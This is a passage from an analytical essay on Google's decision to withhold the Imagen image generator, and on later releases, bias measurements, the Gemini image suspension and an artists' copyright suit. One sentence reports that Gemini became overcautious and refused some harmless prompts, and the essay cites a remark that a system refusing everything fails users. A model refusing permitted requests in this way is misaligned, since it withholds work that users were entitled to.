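The conclusion also requires judging that the harm would outweigh the good. The authors say that such models could extend human creativity and give artists new tools, but they do not weigh these benefits against the harm. Their point about who gets hurt suggests how they might have done so. The people who would enjoy the tool are largely not the people it would demean, so its popularity would not show that the harm was acceptable.

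The paper mentions the shortage of methods for measuring bias after the decision to withhold the model, as a subject for future research. On the project's website, Google Research's *Imagen*, the team gives this shortage more weight and calls established metrics "an essential component of establishing responsible model release practices". If that is right, Google could not have released Imagen responsibly in 2022, however well the model did in internal tests, because nobody had agreed on what a good result would be.

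The Imagen paper says that concerns about misuse and bias "inform" the decision to withhold the model, and that awareness of the data's limitations helps to "guide" it. Neither verb implies that a single finding decided the question, or that Google would have released a model trained on cleaner data.

They also allowed for a later release, but set different conditions in the paper and on the website. In the paper, they write that "a multitude of data challenges" must be addressed before models like Imagen can safely go into products. On the website, they rule out public use "without further safeguards in place". Google could meet the second condition by filtering prompts and images, without changing the data.

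Google's use of the audit was unusual because the company cited outsiders' research on a dataset as a reason to hold back its own model. Birhane and colleagues had examined LAION-400M and had no part in Imagen, but Saharia and colleagues wrote that the audit "informs our assessment that Imagen is not suitable for public use". Google could cite the audit this way only because LAION-400M was public and Google had said that it used the dataset. OpenAI had not published the training data for DALL-E 2, so outsiders could not have audited that data in the same way.

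### The argument from misuse

The authors cover misuse in part of one sentence, naming harassment and the spread of misinformation and citing a law article on deepfakes (fabricated pictures or videos of real people).

This argument would hold even if the training data were clean and perfectly balanced. A forged photograph of a riot can be believable without stereotypes, and a better model would make it more believable. Better data might reduce stereotyping, but preventing forgery requires controlling who uses the model and for what. A model trained without pornography would probably be worse at making sexual pictures of a real person, though, so better data may also limit that kind of misuse. The authors list Imagen's difficulty with drawing people among their reasons for withholding it, but that difficulty would if anything have made it less useful for impersonation.

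Misuse is a better reason for keeping the code private than for refusing a demo. Google could not have recalled published code or seen what people did with it, but it could have run a demo on its own computers, refused prompts and banned users. Saharia and colleagues withheld both the code and a demo, although the danger they describe comes from "unrestricted open-access", which a demo with a waiting list would not have offered.

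### What other developers did

OpenAI was running that kind of demo at the time. Its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) came out on 18 May, five days before the Imagen preprint. Early users had made over 3 million images in about a month, and OpenAI was starting to admit up to 1,000 more people a week. OpenAI said it was running the preview to learn about the model's capabilities and limitations.

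That summer OpenAI changed how DALL-E 2 handled prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, users in an internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The company applied the technique to the system around the model, so it did not have to correct the training data. It moved to a wider test version in July 2022, as part of what it calls "phased deployment". OpenAI gave some people access because it was unsure how its model would behave, whereas Google withheld Imagen from the public for the same reason.

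An article archived in the AI Incident Database calls OpenAI's approach "a positive step", because the company had let businesses use its earlier language model GPT-3 while scholars were still testing it for bias. It also quotes OpenAI's admission that even a harmless preview "could motivate various actors to increase their investment" in the technology.

Stability AI, a London start-up, went much further in August 2022 and published Stable Diffusion for anyone to download. The journalist Joanna Stern compared the company's own web service, DreamStudio, with DALL-E 2. DALL-E 2 rejected a prompt that named Elon Musk, but DreamStudio generated the image. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, saw no reason to restrict images of public figures, and a spokesperson pointed out that American law protects parody. The parody argument is a fair defence of satire, but it does not cover the harassment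 of private people or address stereotypes.

Google's other teams followed the same policy as Imagen's. Parti, a text-to-image model that Google presented in June 2022, predicts an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts words. In *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), its developers cite the same audit and decline to release their models, code or data. They also provide some evidence that the Imagen paper lacks. Most of their training data was heavily filtered, but adding LAION-400M at a later stage of training improved the model's performance and also led it to produce sexual or otherwise explicit images in some contexts. The developers wrote that Parti was not intended for generating images of people, and they used animals as the main characters in many sample prompts. They thank Denton, among many other colleagues, for discussions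 and guidance.

Later in 2022, Google Research's *Imagen Video* team wrote on its website that its text-to-video model and the model's text encoder "were trained on problematic data". Filters could remove much of the explicit and violent content, but stereotypes were harder to detect. The team would not release the model or its source code "until these concerns are mitigated".

### Objections to the decision

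Birhane and colleagues had published their audit seven months before the Imagen preprint, so Google had time to learn what was in LAION-400M. Saharia and colleagues do not explain why they used it or say when they trained the model. In their defence, Schuhmann had offered the dataset for research, not for products, and Google kept to those terms by training a research model on it and then withholding the model. Parti's results suggest that LAION-400M made the pictures better, which may be a more practical reason they used it.

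Withholding a model limits only the harm from its images. It doesn't help people who never agreed to have their pictures in the data, because Google had already trained on the photographs. The paper's record scores may also have encouraged other teams to train on LAION-400M.

Google could instead have dropped the dataset and trained Imagen again. It had some 460 million other image-text pairs, most of them filtered. Training had taken 256 of Google's own AI chips for the 64-pixel model and 128 for the models that enlarged its images, and the company could afford to repeat it. A retrained model would probably have produced less pornography, but it would still have learned stereotypes from ordinary photographs and from T5-XXL. Filtering can also introduce bias. In 2022, OpenAI found that removing sexual and violent images from DALL-E 2's training data had made the model draw fewer women.

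Alex Dimakis, a computer scientist who advised one of Imagen's contributors, discussed a way to work with smaller datasets in a CNN report carried by KRDO, but thought it would solve only some of the problems. People building a smaller dataset can choose the images more deliberately, but the dataset is not automatically more diverse. Retraining would have weakened the case for withholding Imagen, but the stereotypes and the risk of misuse would have remained.

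Another objection is that withholding the model kept outsiders from checking it. The Imagen paper acknowledges this drawback and describes plans for a framework that would balance "the value of external auditing" against the risks of open access. It also praises an outside audit of Imagen's training data, although Google's decision prevented a similar audit of the model. Readers had only a short paragraph about Imagen's social biases. The sample pictures did not help, since the CNN report noted that neither Imagen's website nor DALL-E 2's showed any realistic-looking people. MIT Technology Review complained in May 2022 that Google and OpenAI were showing off cute animals even though they knew their models could produce awful content and had no idea how to fix the problem.

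Google later allowed some outside scrutiny in the South Asian study that Denton co-wrote. OpenAI's preview gave outsiders more freedom to choose their prompts, and the company said its early users helped improve its safety processes. Although this is OpenAI's own account, it is some evidence that Google could have learned more by admitting a few thousand people.

It is also doubtful that the decision protected anyone much. By the end of September 2022, Stable Diffusion was free to download and DALL-E 2 was open to anyone who signed up. Google had also published Imagen's method, even though it withheld the model. In April 2023 a research group at Stability AI released DeepFloyd IF, which closely follows Imagen's design, with a T5-XXL encoder and a chain of three diffusion models. The group trained it on LAION data. OpenAI's worry that a demonstration would spur competitors applied to Imagen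 too, although the public had never been able to use it.

Google itself later took other models into account when assessing misuse. *Imagen 3* (Imagen 3 Team, 2024), a report on a successor model, describes tests of whether the model could help with fraud, for example by drawing fake login pages. The team found no evidence of dangerous capabilities "compared to existing affordances for malicious actors", such as open-source image generators and ordinary image search. By that standard, the misuse argument against releasing Imagen became much weaker in August 2022.

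The argument from bias is stronger. Stereotyped pictures do more harm when more people see them, and Google could have used its search engine to bring Imagen to far more people than a start-up could reach. Google's delay may therefore have done some good even when similar models were available elsewhere, but no one has measured how much.

### From a restricted trial to Google's products

Google intended from early on to build products with this technology. In its 2022 post on Imagen and Parti, *How AI creates photorealistic images from text*, Google said it wanted to bring "user experiences based on these models to the world" responsibly. As a first safeguard, it was adding easily identifiable watermarks to the images. It was also running experiments on how the models represented people and cultures.

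The public first used Imagen in November 2022 through AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying out Google's experimental systems. A post on the technology news site Slashdot, quoting The Verge, describes the trial as a way to collect early feedback. Users had two tightly limited options: designing parts of a cartoon city in "City Dreamer", or dressing a small monster and making it dance in "Wobble". Because the trial allowed no open-ended prompts and no pictures of people, it avoided most of the dangers described in Section 6, but Google could learn little about those dangers from it.

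Google made Imagen much more widely available in 2023. Its *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2* lists image generation in Search, Slides and the video-calling service Meet, as well as a paid service for developers. Companies such as Canva and Snap used that service to offer Imagen to millions of people. In August 2023 Google introduced SynthID for some customers of the paid service. SynthID adds an invisible watermark that Google's software can detect, which helps people recognise forgeries but doesn't reduce stereotypes in the images.

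It is unclear whether the version of Imagen in these products was trained on the same data as the research model. Google announced Imagen 2 in December 2023 without naming the training datasets.

### The Gemini suspension

In February 2024 Google let users of its chatbot Gemini create pictures, including ones of people, with Imagen 2. Within weeks, users had shared images of Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War, and of American founding fathers who were not white. Google suspended Gemini's ability to create pictures of people on 22 February. Prabhakar Raghavan, then the senior vice president responsible, explained the next day that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and failed to account for cases that clearly should not show a range. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

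Google had overcorrected for the bias that Section 6 describes. A prompt for a German soldier in 1943 does not mention race, but the date and the army strongly suggest it. A rule that adds racial variety whenever the user leaves race out will produce inaccurate images for such prompts.

The episode also supports the authors' view that the field lacked good measures. The pictures of soldiers would have scored as an improvement on a simple count of skin tones, and also on the statistical score suggested in the Imagen paper, which cannot distinguish a stereotype from a historical fact.

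Google began letting users generate pictures of people again in late August 2024 with Imagen 3, at first only for paying users. It still did not allow photorealistic images of identifiable people or any depictions of children.

### Imagen 3 and its successors

The Imagen 3 report covers safety in far more detail than Section 6. The team removed unsafe, violent, low-quality and AI-generated images from the training data. It reduced the influence of near-duplicates so the model would be less likely to copy particular pictures. It also used Google's Gemini models to write additional captions, which addressed the poor quality of alt text, and filtered out captions that were unsafe or contained personal information. People inside and outside Google tried to provoke harmful output before the launch, and the team looked specifically for historical inaccuracies.

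The Imagen 3 report does not name the model's training dataset. It describes the data only as "a large dataset comprising images, text and associated annotations", without giving its size or stating whether any of it came from LAION. Outsiders therefore cannot audit Imagen 3's training data as Birhane and colleagues audited LAION-400M.

The Imagen 3 team published the kind of bias figures that the Imagen paper had left to future work. A group separate from the model's developers generated 100 images for each of 140 professions and sorted the images by perceived gender and skin tone, using the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), for skin tone.

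| Images of people in 140 professions | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Skin tone 1–3 | 71% | 59% |
| Skin tone 4–6 | 24% | 27% |
| Skin tone 7–8 | 5% | 13% |
| Skin tone 9–10 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Perceived as female | 30% | 36% |
| Perceived as under 35, among women | 94% | 86% |
| Perceived as under 35, among men | 64% | 60% |

Imagen 3 still generated mostly light-skinned people and mostly men, and almost never generated anyone with very dark skin. It also made women look younger than men. Saharia and colleagues had cited a tendency towards lighter skin as a reason to withhold the first Imagen, but Google released Imagen 3 with a measured bias in the same direction. In its report, the team stresses that the new model was less biased than Imagen 2, but does not set a threshold for how small the bias had to be for release.

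These averages do not show how the model drew any one profession. If it drew women for every nurse and men for every engineer, the overall share of women could still be 36%. A second test, which used general prompts about people, comes closer to measuring variety within a single prompt. Half of the prompts produced people of only one perceived gender with Imagen 2, compared with 15% with Imagen 3. This is a large improvement, but the report does not give the number of images per prompt, and a small number would make uniform results more likely by chance.

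The team also took a different view of refusal. It writes that a system that refused every request could count as safe under Google's policies, but "would obviously fail to serve the needs of a user". The Imagen authors had accepted that drawback in 2022 when they withheld the model from the public.

Google announced Imagen 4 in May 2025, again with SynthID watermarks. The same year, it introduced image models that are part of Gemini, including *Nano Banana* and *Nano Banana Pro*, which both appear in gwern.net's *'Google Imagen' directory*. In the Gemini app, Google added a visible mark to Nano Banana's pictures in addition to the invisible SynthID watermark.

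### The artists' lawsuit

In April 2024 the photographer Jingna Zhang and the cartoonists Sarah Andersen, Hope Larson and Jessica Fink sued Google in a federal court in California. They alleged that Google had infringed their copyright by copying their pictures to train Imagen. Their complaint relied on Google's disclosure that it had used LAION-400M, which artists could search for their own work. The court later combined the case with a suit by authors over Google's language models.

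The combined case was still undecided in October 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors' bid* (2026). The two sides had argued over class certification and were waiting for a ruling. Certification would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Google maintains that ownership, licensing and damages need separate proof for each work, which would count against certifying a class. Seven textbook authors had also asked to join the case and lead a group of their own. Google and the existing plaintiffs' lawyers opposed the request, and the court set a hearing for 6 January 2027.

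The suit shows that naming a dataset can expose a developer to legal action. But it cannot be why Google stopped naming datasets, because the company had already kept quiet about Imagen 2's data four months before the artists sued.
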